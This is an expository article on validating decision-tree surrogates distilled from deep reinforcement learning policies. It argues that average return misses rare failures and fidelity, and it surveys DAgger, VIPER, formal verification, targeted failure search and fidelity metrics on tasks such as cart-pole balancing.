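# Validating distilled surrogate policies in explainable reinforcement learning: why cumulative reward is not enough

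## What a distilled surrogate policy is and what it is used for

A distilled surrogate policy is a small, readable controller that imitates a larger one, usually a neural network. After the network is trained, engineers record what it does in many situations and fit a simpler model, most often a decision tree, to the record. This fitting is called distillation, the network is called the teacher, and the simpler model is called the surrogate. Some engineers then run the surrogate in place of the network, while others leave the network in control and use the surrogate to explain it.

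Researchers usually judge a surrogate by whether it scores as well as its teacher on the task. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) argue that validation "must extend beyond standard cumulative reward metrics". Their paper is a Master's seminar project on a toy problem, but the point is general. How far it holds depends on how the surrogate was produced and what its makers claim about it.

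### Reinforcement learning and the unreadable policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, called an episode, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. (Training usually discounts later rewards, while evaluations mostly report the plain sum.) Many algorithms also learn a value function. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses Q(s, a) for the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) for the expected total when following the policy from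 s.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and people cannot understand it by reading its weights. Al-Tamari and Kadour's teacher has four inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, or about 67,000 adjustable numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason. *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Araballi, Khan and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose network sets the main engine to −0.37 and the side thruster to 0.02. An engineer who inspects the weights cannot tell whether the craft's tilt led to these settings or some interaction of position and speed did. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) adds that users hesitate to deploy a policy with no guarantee of stability or robustness, and that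 small microcontrollers may be unable to run a deep network.

A readable model can also be trained from the start, though this used to work badly. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older method that learns a tree policy directly. After 200,000 practice runs, its return was 104.3 out of a possible 200 on a simple balancing problem that their distilled trees solved perfectly. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) report in *VESPA* that trees trained directly by reinforcement learning now compete with neural networks on several benchmarks. Distillation remains the obvious choice when a good network already exists, and the only choice when the goal is to explain that network.

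### The balancing task

Much of the evidence about surrogates comes from a problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller earns one point for every time step that the pole stays up.

The problem has two versions with different actions. In the discrete version, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at each step. According to *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, the standard software for such experiments, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older release). Every episode starts with all four variables within 0.05 of zero, so the pole is nearly upright and still.

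In the continuous version, the controller can apply any force between −3 and 3 newtons. Some papers, including Al-Tamari and Kadour's, call this action a torque, although it is a sideways force on the cart. An episode of Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* ends when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) or after 1,000 steps. A "perfect" return is therefore 200, 500 or 1,000, depending on the version.

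A surrogate can reproduce the teacher's action exactly when there are only two possible pushes. If the force can instead take any value in a range, a tree with one fixed force per leaf can only approximate the teacher's action, and the remaining gap is the quantisation error.

### From network to tree

A decision tree policy is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state variables, such as whether the pole's angular velocity exceeds some threshold. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds an action. König and colleagues describe a tree with L leaves as dividing the state space into L boxes with sides parallel to the axes and one action per box. In the smallest useful example, Bastani and colleagues found that a three-node tree, with one test and two leaves, earns the full 200 points on a variant of the discrete task in which the cart must also travel to the right.

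Boxes fit some control rules poorly. The right push depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity together, so the natural boundary between "push left" and "push right" is a diagonal, which a tree has to approximate with a staircase. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore gave the tree an extra input, the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity, so a single test covers both. Their tree is seven levels deep, so it has at most 128 leaves.

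The simplest way to obtain such a tree from a network is plain imitation, also known as behavioural cloning. This method records the states the teacher visits over many episodes, along with the action it takes in each, and fits the tree to these pairs as in any other prediction problem. Its weakness is that all the states come from the teacher's own paths, and a good teacher keeps the pole almost upright. If the surrogate pushes the wrong way once, the pole leans further than it ever did in the data. The tree has no examples for this situation, so a second mistake is more likely than the first.

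*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a surrogate can perform than its teacher. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the surrogate departs from the teacher's action at rate ε in the states that the teacher visits. The surrogate's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T is the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that this mistake can affect. With one disagreement per thousand states, the bound is 40 for a 200-step episode and 1,000 for a 1,000-step episode, where 1,000 is the largest total loss possible. These are worst cases, but in some problems the excess loss does grow with the square of T.

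Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which gathers data in the places where the surrogate itself ends up:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Put the surrogate in control and record the states it reaches, including those that its own mistakes lead to.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, refit the surrogate on the whole collection and return to step 2. At the end, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

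*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. The loop is laborious when the teacher is a human driver, but each lookup takes just one evaluation when the teacher is a network.

The loop gives a better guarantee. If the surrogate errs at rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, it loses at most uTε in reward relative to the teacher, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher recovers quickly, u is a small constant and the loss grows at most in proportion to T. In the balancing task, however, u can be as large as T because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, a wrong push that drops the pole forfeits every remaining point. The bound is then quadratic in T again.

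Plain DAgger gives every disagreement with the teacher equal weight, and Bastani and colleagues use a hypothetical corridor to show how this can mislead. The controller starts in the middle. The right end has a reward slightly smaller than T, and stepping down just before the left end gives a reward of exactly T. The teacher goes left and steps down. A surrogate that always goes left matches the teacher in all states except one, but it misses the step down and gets no reward, while a surrogate that always goes right differs from the teacher almost everywhere and still gets nearly T.

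VIPER, the extraction algorithm that Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger, therefore weights each state by how much a wrong action there would reduce the return. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the teacher's expected return from s minus its expected return after the worst available action. The weight is close to zero when the pole is upright and still, because either push will do, and large when the pole is near its limit, because the wrong push ends the episode. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, samples a training set from the accumulated data with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fits the tree with CART, a standard tree-learning method. It can compute the weights before there is a tree because they depend on the worst action, not the one the tree will choose. For teachers without a value function, VIPER replaces Q with the logarithm of the teacher's probability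 for each action.

On a version of the video game Pong with seven state variables instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for perfect play, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is VIPER's accuracy in the critical states. VIPER's theoretical guarantee assumes a convex loss, which tree fitting does not have, so for actual trees VIPER is a heuristic and its results need testing. It also does not keep trees small on every task. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had a return of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read.

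A paper that cites VIPER may not use it. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe VIPER's objective in their review of earlier work, but they collect data by running the teacher with random noise added to its actions and recording how it recovers. The noise adds states away from upright, but these are still on the teacher's disturbed path, and the surrogate's own mistakes may lead to other states.

### Other readable models

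Trees with constant leaves are the most common surrogates, but not the only ones. *ReShap* (2026) uses decision trees alongside linear and logistic regression, which give the reader only a list of coefficients to interpret. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils an off-the-shelf network into a tree and then prunes the tree in steps, so that readers can inspect the simplification as well.

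Other families also divide the state space into regions but allow more complex behaviour within each region. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses oblique trees, whose tests combine several variables so that the boundaries between regions can be diagonal, and places a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. Deproost and colleagues assign each state to the nearest of a set of reference points, each with its own linear formula. Araballi and colleagues use fuzzy rules, which are IF-THEN statements whose conditions hold to a degree, so the action changes smoothly from one rule's region to the next. Another approach searches for a short program or a closed formula that reproduces the policy, although Araballi and colleagues think it scales badly to states with many variables.

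All of these extensions make the surrogate harder to interpret. A linear leaf can follow a smooth teacher much more closely than a constant can, which reduces the quantisation error, but the reader has to work through a weighted sum instead of a single number. Deproost and colleagues concede that people find oblique cuts harder to read than simple comparisons.

### Three claims made for a surrogate

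Papers on distillation make three different claims for their surrogates, sometimes within one abstract.

The replacement claim is that the surrogate can do the teacher's job. Al-Tamari and Kadour's primary stated goal is for the tree to replace the network without a loss in control quality. Bastani and colleagues also intend the tree to be used this way, since it is the policy whose safety they prove. The teacher is no longer used after distillation, so the evidence has to concern only how the surrogate behaves in closed loop with the system it controls and what one can prove about that loop. Agreement with the teacher is strictly irrelevant to this claim, and in the corridor, the surrogate that always goes right is an almost perfect replacement.

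When a surrogate is used as an explanation, the claim is that a person who reads it learns what the teacher does, or why. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues make this claim when they try to explain opaque policies through a small model whose actions stay close to the original's. The teacher network may well remain in control. A high return is weak evidence for the claim, because two policies can earn the same return in different ways. Supporting the claim requires fidelity, meaning measured agreement between surrogate and teacher on a stated set of states, and evidence that the surrogate represents the teacher correctly and that people can read it.

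The transfer claim is that we can learn something about the teacher from a proof about the surrogate. Authors seldom state it this directly. Araballi and colleagues come close when they present the rules they extracted from the lander's network as a means of human verification. If the network still flies the craft, the policy that a person has checked is not the one in control. Supporting the transfer claim would require a bound on how much the two policies differ throughout the region the proof covers, and an argument that this difference cannot break the proven property as it feeds back through the control loop. Bastani and colleagues do not make the claim. Their checks found a flaw in a tree that played a toy version of Pong, and they note that the original network did not have this flaw but that they cannot know whether it has others.

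### What it means to certify a policy

Certifying a policy means giving evidence that a stated property holds for a stated model of the system over a stated number of steps. In a typical definition, from König and colleagues, a policy is safe if the system, started from any state in a set S₀, stays inside a safe set at every step up to a horizon n. The certificate applies only to the chosen start states, safe set and horizon, and to the chosen function for predicting the next state from the current state and action. König and colleagues aim to certify 200 steps of the balancing task, while the safety proof of Bastani and colleagues covers ten steps of a linear approximation to it. The benchmark's track has no friction, so neither proof would cover a real cart with a sticking wheel.

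Legal certification is a separate matter, although some papers invoke it. Al-Tamari and Kadour cite ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act, but neither text requires a readable surrogate. The vocabulary part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and evidence that a system meets its functional safety objectives. The concept-phase part, also ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), excludes nominal performance, which is the closest thing in the standard to what average return measures. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It requires the instructions for use to describe a system's means of explaining its output only "where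 applicable", a qualification missing from the quotation in *ORCAID*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, these duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the rest.

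## What cumulative reward can and cannot show

Average return is the mean total reward over a set of test episodes. It is easy to measure, and matching the teacher's average return is reasonable evidence that a surrogate does the task equally well. The measure can still be misleading for three reasons. The reward may not depend on a property that matters, such as how smoothly the controller acts. The test episodes are only a sample, so a sufficiently rare failure will probably not occur in any of them. Many rewards also have a maximum, and policies that reach it get the same score even if some are much closer to failing than others.

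A more detailed reward can cover a property that the original reward omits and break ties between policies, but it does little to expose rare failures. Finding those failures or ruling them out takes more episodes, a targeted search or a proof.

### Properties that the reward leaves out

The balancing task gives one point for every step within its limits, so a controller gets the same reward whether the pole leans 11 degrees or stands upright, and whether it slams the cart back and forth or barely moves it. Bastani and colleagues found that their network and the tree they extracted from it both had perfect returns on this task, but neither was stable in the control-theory sense of settling at the upright position.

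Cumulative reward also does not measure whether the surrogate acts like its teacher. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that performance alone does not indicate how far a distilled controller matches or explains the original. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a distilled tree had an average return of 233 on the lunar lander task, while its teacher had 149. The tree may be an excellent replacement for the network, but it must fly the craft differently, so someone who reads the tree to understand the network could be misled.

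Finally, an average return depends on the start states used to compute it. Gymnasium's balancing episodes all start close to the centre with the pole nearly upright, so their mean return doesn't show how a policy performs when the cart starts near the end of the track. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward-based evaluation mostly reflects behaviour under training conditions and gives little insight into edge cases. It proposes evolving a varied set of start states and examining what the policy does from each.

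### Failures too rare to appear in the test

König and colleagues compared return with formal proof on the discrete balancing task. They used VIPER to extract 21 trees from a neural network, with three random seeds for each of seven size limits from 2 to 128 leaves. They also trained 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning, so only the VIPER trees are distilled surrogates. From each group they took three policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. They measured the returns of these six policies again over 1,000 episodes, and used a verifier to try to prove that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track for 200 steps from every permitted start state.

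All six policies had a near-maximal average return, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one policy, it could prove safety only up to step 27. Ranking the policies by return also gave a different order from ranking them by the number of steps proven safe.

A missing safety proof is weaker evidence that a policy is unsafe than an actual failure. The verifier tracks sets of states that can be slightly larger than the true ones, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. It also sometimes ran out of memory, and the number of proven steps is then only a lower bound. König and colleagues therefore looked for real failures by simulating episodes from sampled start states. They found failures in two of the six policies, VIPER trees of depth 3 and 10. The depth-10 tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. They report no failures for the other four policies,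 which may or may not be safe.

A normal test is very unlikely to reveal the depth-10 tree's failures. The tree's estimated failure rate is p = 12/100,000,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per episode, and the probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 episodes this is about 0.00012, so roughly one evaluator in 8,000 would see a failure. A 95% chance of seeing one requires about 25 million episodes. Each failure reduces an episode's return by at most 500 points, so failures lower the expected return by at most 0.00006 points, which is negligible.

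Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient in safety-critical domains. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead weighs the harm of failures against the benefit of normal operation. In its example, a self-driving car company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, so a car that crashes more often than that is not worth deploying. By this standard, the depth-10 tree would be good enough for many uses, but its average return over 1,000 episodes could not establish that.

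König and colleagues also fine-tuned SYMPOL trees on start states from which their proofs had failed. On the balancing task, the mean number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the mean return fell from 496 to 423. They suspect the return fell because the fine-tuning episodes ended at step 200, whereas the return counts 500 steps. An evaluator who chose between the old and new trees by return would usually have kept the ones proven for fewer steps. But fine-tuning improved both measures on a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The mean return rose from 84 to 92, and the share of start regions with a proof rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

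### What a clean test is worth

The same arithmetic applies to any test without failures. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n successes, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Episodes, all successful | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance that the test misses a 1-in-100 failure |
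|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the same bounds for 20 and 50 trials. According to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), researchers commonly evaluate cloned robot policies on fewer than 50 runs. Bastani and colleagues reported that their toy Pong network played perfectly over 50 episodes, and that the 31-node tree they extracted from it also played perfectly. Their solver then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillates and may miss it. Both results can be true, since a policy that loses one game in 17 could still play 50 episodes without a loss.

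Reporting returns as a mean and a spread can hide rare failures. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* gives the teacher's return on the balancing task as 500 ± 0. The zero means that all the sampled episodes had the same return, but the teacher could still fail in episodes that were not sampled. The number of episodes would be more informative. The distilled tree's return is 488 ± 59, with a mean about 2% below the teacher's. If 59 is the standard deviation across episodes, the tree could be balancing the pole for all 500 steps in 96% of episodes and dropping it some 300 steps early in the other 4%. A safety argument should report the failure count, because the mean alone does not distinguish this pattern from a 2% loss in every episode.

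The rule holds only if the episodes are independent and come from the distribution of situations the policy will meet in use. *Physical AI* cautions that robot trials can be correlated through a shared setup, operator or continuous run, and that the bounds do not establish robustness to a change in conditions. Evaluators should also not use the same episodes to choose the best of many surrogates and then to certify it, because its clean record may be due to luck.

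*CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify policies from their test episodes alone, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If some episodes fail, more are needed, and the number rises quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort. However, an evaluator who checks the result repeatedly and stops once it looks good needs a bound designed for sequential testing, because the standard formula assumes the number of episodes was fixed in advance.

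### Ties at the top of the scale

Cumulative reward cannot distinguish two policies that balance the pole for 500 steps from every start, no matter how many episodes are run. One might keep the pole within a degree of upright and the other let it swing to 11 degrees. Both would earn exactly 500, even though the difference would matter if someone bumped the cart.

Thresholds also create ties between policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a return of 490 as its threshold for the balancing task, the same value König and colleagues used to select their six policies. A policy that loses nearly all its points in 2% of episodes still averages 490, as does one that fails in 4% of episodes, on average halfway through. Both pass, as does any policy with a higher return, including a flawless one.

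Uesato and colleagues had a similar problem with failure counts. They tried to pick the version least likely to fall over from 50 versions of a simulated humanoid's controller, saved at different points in its training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so they could only have chosen among these at random, although the versions differed in reliability. Even visible differences take many trials to confirm. *Physical AI* reports that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

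Tied rewards also make it harder for automated tests to find failures. Many testing tools modify start states and keep those that lead to low rewards. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tried several on a balancing network that fails from about 0.2% of start states in a wider range than Gymnasium's. All successful episodes earned the same reward, so the tools could not use reward to distinguish near misses from easy successes. Random testing needed 492 episodes on average to find the first failure, while the three tools guided mainly by reward needed between 1,617 and 2,341.

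### Would a better reward solve the problem?

Changing the reward can address the problem of missing properties. If smoothness matters, the designer can subtract points for abrupt actions, and if an upright pole is better than a leaning one, the reward can fall with the angle. A graded reward also breaks many ties, because a pole that wobbles at 11 degrees gets a different score from one that stands still. The designer has to think of each property beforehand and decide how many points it is worth, but that is true of any specification.

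Including a safety constraint in the reward does not solve the problem of rare failures. In König and colleagues' experiment, the reward already covered the safety constraint completely. The controller earned a point for each step until it reached an unsafe state and nothing afterwards, so any failure reduced that episode's return. The failures went unnoticed because almost no test episode contained one.

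Raising the penalty for failure does not change this. Suppose a failure carries a penalty of C points and happens with a small probability p. The expected return then falls by pC, and the standard error of an estimate from n episodes is about C√(p/n). Relative to pC, the error is about 1/√(pn), which does not depend on C. A larger penalty makes a failure easier to notice if the sample contains one, but doesn't make that more likely. For the depth-10 tree and 1,000 episodes, pn is 0.00012, so the estimate will almost certainly include no penalties.

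A larger penalty can still help in training, where the policy changes in response to the failures it encounters. When König and colleagues fine-tuned trees on the balancing task, they subtracted 100 points at the first unsafe state. They ran two versions of the procedure with this same reward. One drew half of its start states from regions where a proof had failed, and the other used only the standard starts. The version with targeted starts proved as many steps after two rounds as the other did after ten, so the choice of start states clearly mattered. They did not run a version without the penalty, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

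A graded reward can also help a search for failures, depending on how closely low rewards track failure. In the underpowered-car task, Lin and colleagues found that successful starts close to the failures had low rewards. MDPFuzz, a reward-guided tool, needed 96 episodes to find a failure, against 2,177 for random testing. In the lunar lander task, some safe landings also had low rewards, and the reward-guided tools did slightly worse than random testing.

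### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is inefficient because most episodes cover easy situations. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose controller fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 random episodes to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100, which is roughly the number of failures needed for an estimate accurate to 10%. König and colleagues could run 100 million episodes because the balancing task takes very little compute to simulate. For most systems, it is more practical to concentrate tests where failures are likely.

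Uesato and colleagues showed how much this can save. Their humanoid controller fell in about one of 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. A random test would need more episodes than the training itself to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall. The difficulty is that a program cannot learn to predict failures from data that contain almost none. They solved it by using records of earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fell more often:

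1. During training, record each start state, the stage of training and whether the episode ended in a fall.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start state.
3. Draw many start states at random, which costs almost nothing, and run the final controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new start states until the controller fails.

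For the median humanoid controller, this search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. It took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. On a driving task, the median saving was a factor of 198.

A search of this kind finds failures but does not measure how common they are, because it deliberately picks hard cases. Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, which meant testing risky start states more often than they occur naturally and weighting each observed failure to cancel the oversampling. They accepted a start state x for testing with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted risk, and weighted a failure there in proportion to 1/√f(x). The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never assigns zero risk to a start state that can lead to failure. For the humanoid, getting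 within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The method's weakness is its assumption that the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one. If the final controller has a new kind of failure that the predictor rates as very low risk, the method will rarely test it and will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Old records can also be out of date. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, re-ran 4,547 recorded episodes of a parking task with the fully trained controller. It succeeded in 71 episodes logged as failures and failed in 20 logged as successes. Their method uses the log to train a model that simulates whole episodes, then searches for start conditions that end badly in the simulation. On three tasks,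 it found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the best earlier method with the same number of real simulator runs.

These experiments all tested neural networks. The log-based methods do not carry over directly to a distilled tree, because a tree fitted to a network's actions has no reinforcement learning log of its own. The teacher's log might be a poor substitute, since the surrogate can fail where the teacher does not, as the toy Pong tree did. VIPER produces a series of intermediate trees, and their failures might predict the final tree's failures better than the teacher's log would, but this would need testing.

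Lin and colleagues offer a simpler method that needs no log. The tester states in advance which situations should be hardest, such as a cart that starts far from the centre and moves fast. The method tests those first and spreads the remaining tests evenly over the range of starts. On the balancing task, it found the first failure after 63 episodes on average, compared with 492 for random testing. It did less well on the underpowered-car task, where the tester's guess about the hardest starts was slightly wrong, but it still needed only 444 episodes, about a fifth of what random testing took.

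Targeted search is therefore a much more efficient way to find rare failures than running more random episodes, and an evaluator should try it before attempting a proof. Finding one failure is enough to show that the policy is unsafe. If the search finds none, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed a failure.

### What return does establish

Low return is strong evidence against the claim that a surrogate can replace its teacher. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a tree for the half-cheetah robot had a return of 5,023 against its teacher's 8,898, which is enough to show that it does not do the same job. Return also worked well as a first filter in König and colleagues' experiment. A threshold of 490 over 30 episodes eliminated 18 of the 21 VIPER trees, and all 18 had concrete failures within 200 steps. However, at least two of the three trees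 that passed could also fail.

High return is informative because it is measured by running the surrogate in closed loop, so it includes the effect of compounding errors. A surrogate can agree with its teacher in 99% of recorded states and still fail when its few errors compound. Bastani and colleagues prove that the teacher's expected return minus the surrogate's equals the sum, over all steps of an episode, of the expected value of V(s) − Q(s, a), where s is a state that the surrogate reaches, a is the action it takes there, and V and Q are the teacher's value functions. Each term is the expected return lost by letting the surrogate choose one action and then handing control back to the teacher.

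The return gap thus measures disagreement by weighting each difference between the surrogate's and the teacher's actions by its effect on return. This is useful when the surrogate is meant to replace the teacher, because harmless differences add nothing to the gap, but it is a drawback when the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher. Gains from actions better than the teacher's can cancel losses from worse ones, so the gap can be zero even when the surrogate acts differently from the teacher.

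Some researchers have good reasons to keep return as the main measure. *SPOT* (2025) argues that a small tree may be unable to represent a complex teacher, and that forcing it to imitate one will work poorly. If the goal is a readable controller that works, it is better to optimize the tree's return directly, which allows for a simpler strategy. The corridor example of Bastani and colleagues supports this, since the surrogate that disagreed with the teacher almost everywhere performed nearly as well.

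Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, choose return because they want a guarantee for trees of a fixed size. They treat each leaf as a group of situations that must share an action. If the teacher's Q-values have a similar pattern across the group, one action suits all of them and little return is lost. For a single controller and a balanced tree with at most L leaves, they show that the loss grows no faster than Q_max·√(ε/(log₂(L + 1) − 1)), where Q_max bounds the size of the Q-values and ε is the average dissimilarity within a leaf. With ε held constant, going from 7 leaves to 127 reduces this bound only by a factor of 1.7, so most of the benefit has to come from better grouping. They also extend the method to teams of controllers, where the reward depends on what all the trees do together and copying each controller separately does not ensure a good joint result.

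The strongest argument for return is that it measures much the same thing as fidelity, which is plausible when comparing easy and hard tasks but does not hold among good surrogates for a single task. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils networks into lists of logical rules and varies how finely the rules divide the state space. Agreement with the teacher rose above 95% on two simple tasks but levelled off near 78% on the lunar lander, the task where the rules never caught up with the teacher's return. The paper describes the two ceilings as "one phenomenon seen through two metrics". But in Dahlin and colleagues' experiment with the underpowered car, standard trees of depth 7, 8 and 9 all matched or slightly exceeded the network's return, while their agreement with its actions kept rising with depth.

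## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches its teacher

Two surrogates with the same return can differ widely in how often they act like their teacher, so fidelity has to be measured separately. The result depends on which states the evaluator tests and how they score differences between the surrogate and the teacher, so a figure such as "95% fidelity" means little unless both are reported.

### Comparing actions

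For discrete actions, the usual measure is the share of tested states in which both policies choose the same action. With π for the teacher, π̂ for the surrogate and S for the set of tested states, the agreement is

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over the states in S, and 1[…] equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they do not. *ReShap* uses this measure, as do Dahlin and colleagues.

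A teacher that strongly favours one action is easy to match. One of the *ReShap* teachers for the video game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf agrees with it perfectly. *ReShap* rightly treats this result as uninformative. If a teacher pushed left in 90% of states and right in the rest, a surrogate that always pushed left would score 90%. Reporting agreement separately for each of the teacher's actions would reveal the problem, because agreement would be 100% for left and 0% for right.

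Agreement can also be too strict a measure. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses a version of the balancing task with 100 numbered actions, in which the force is 3 sin(a) and a runs from 0 to 4π. Most forces correspond to about four action numbers, so a surrogate could choose a different number from the teacher at every step, score 0% agreement and still move the cart almost exactly as the teacher does.

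Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so evaluators measure the size of the gap instead. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖²

over N tested states. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 1 newton counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 newtons. The MSE depends on the units of the action, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. The coefficient of determination, R², removes the units by dividing by the variance of the teacher's actions:

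R² = 1 − MSE / Var(π)

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the teacher's mean action, and a negative value means it does worse.

R² depends on which states are tested. Suppose a surrogate's typical error is 0.1 newtons, so its MSE is 0.01. While the teacher holds an upright pole steady, its forces might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 newtons, and R² would be 0. After a disturbance, the standard deviation might be 1 newton, and the same error would give an R² of 0.99.

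MSE and R² make sense only when the differences between action values are meaningful. The linear regression in *ReShap* predicts the index of a discrete action and rounds it to the nearest whole number. This treats action 9 as halfway between actions 8 and 10, although the numbers are only labels. On Road Runner, a game with 18 actions, these surrogates earned almost no reward.

### Comparing returns from the same start

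Dahlin and colleagues proposed a measure that compares what the two policies achieve. They run the teacher and the surrogate from each of m start states and record the returns, V̂_π(s) and V̂_π̂(s). They call these the empirical value functions, and the normalised difference between them is

NRMSE = √[(1/m) Σ (V̂_π(s) − V̂_π̂(s))²] / max |V̂_π̂(s)|

Because the measure squares the differences, a gain from one start cannot cancel a loss from another, as it can in an average return. However, it compares only returns, so it is zero for two policies that act differently but earn the same return from every start. It also divides by the surrogate's own largest return, so the divisor may differ between surrogates. Dividing by the teacher's largest return would avoid this.

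The value difference did not work especially well in Dahlin and colleagues' experiments. On the underpowered-car task, they compared ordinary trees with soft trees, in which each test combines all the inputs and gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch. They calculated the value difference from 400 start states and the action agreement in 10,000 states. The value difference barely changed with the depth of the tree, and for ordinary trees it rose slightly even as the deeper trees' return caught up with the network's. Among the soft trees, the one with five levels had both the highest agreement and the highest return. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that agreement predicted performance better, though this rests on one network and one task.

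### Which states to test

The simplest choice is to test the surrogate on states from the teacher's own episodes. This shows how well the surrogate predicts the teacher in normal operation but, like behavioural cloning, leaves out the states the surrogate reaches through its own mistakes.

The test states should also come from different episodes than the training states. Dahlin and colleagues distilled networks that drive a simulated car around a track. For each of three tracks, they recorded ten episodes and held out a random tenth of the video frames. Deep trees matched the network on nearly all the held-out frames. But every episode on a track began at the same point with the car at rest, and the ten laps may have been identical, since the three recordings contain 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten. If so, nearly every held-out frame had an exact copy in the training data,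 and the high agreement mostly shows that the trees had memorised one lap. Holding out whole episodes with varied starts would be a better test.

A second option is to test the surrogate on the states it reaches when it is in control, the kind of states DAgger uses for training. These are the right states to test if the surrogate will replace its teacher. They are less useful for explaining the teacher, which may never have encountered them in training and may act more or less arbitrarily there.

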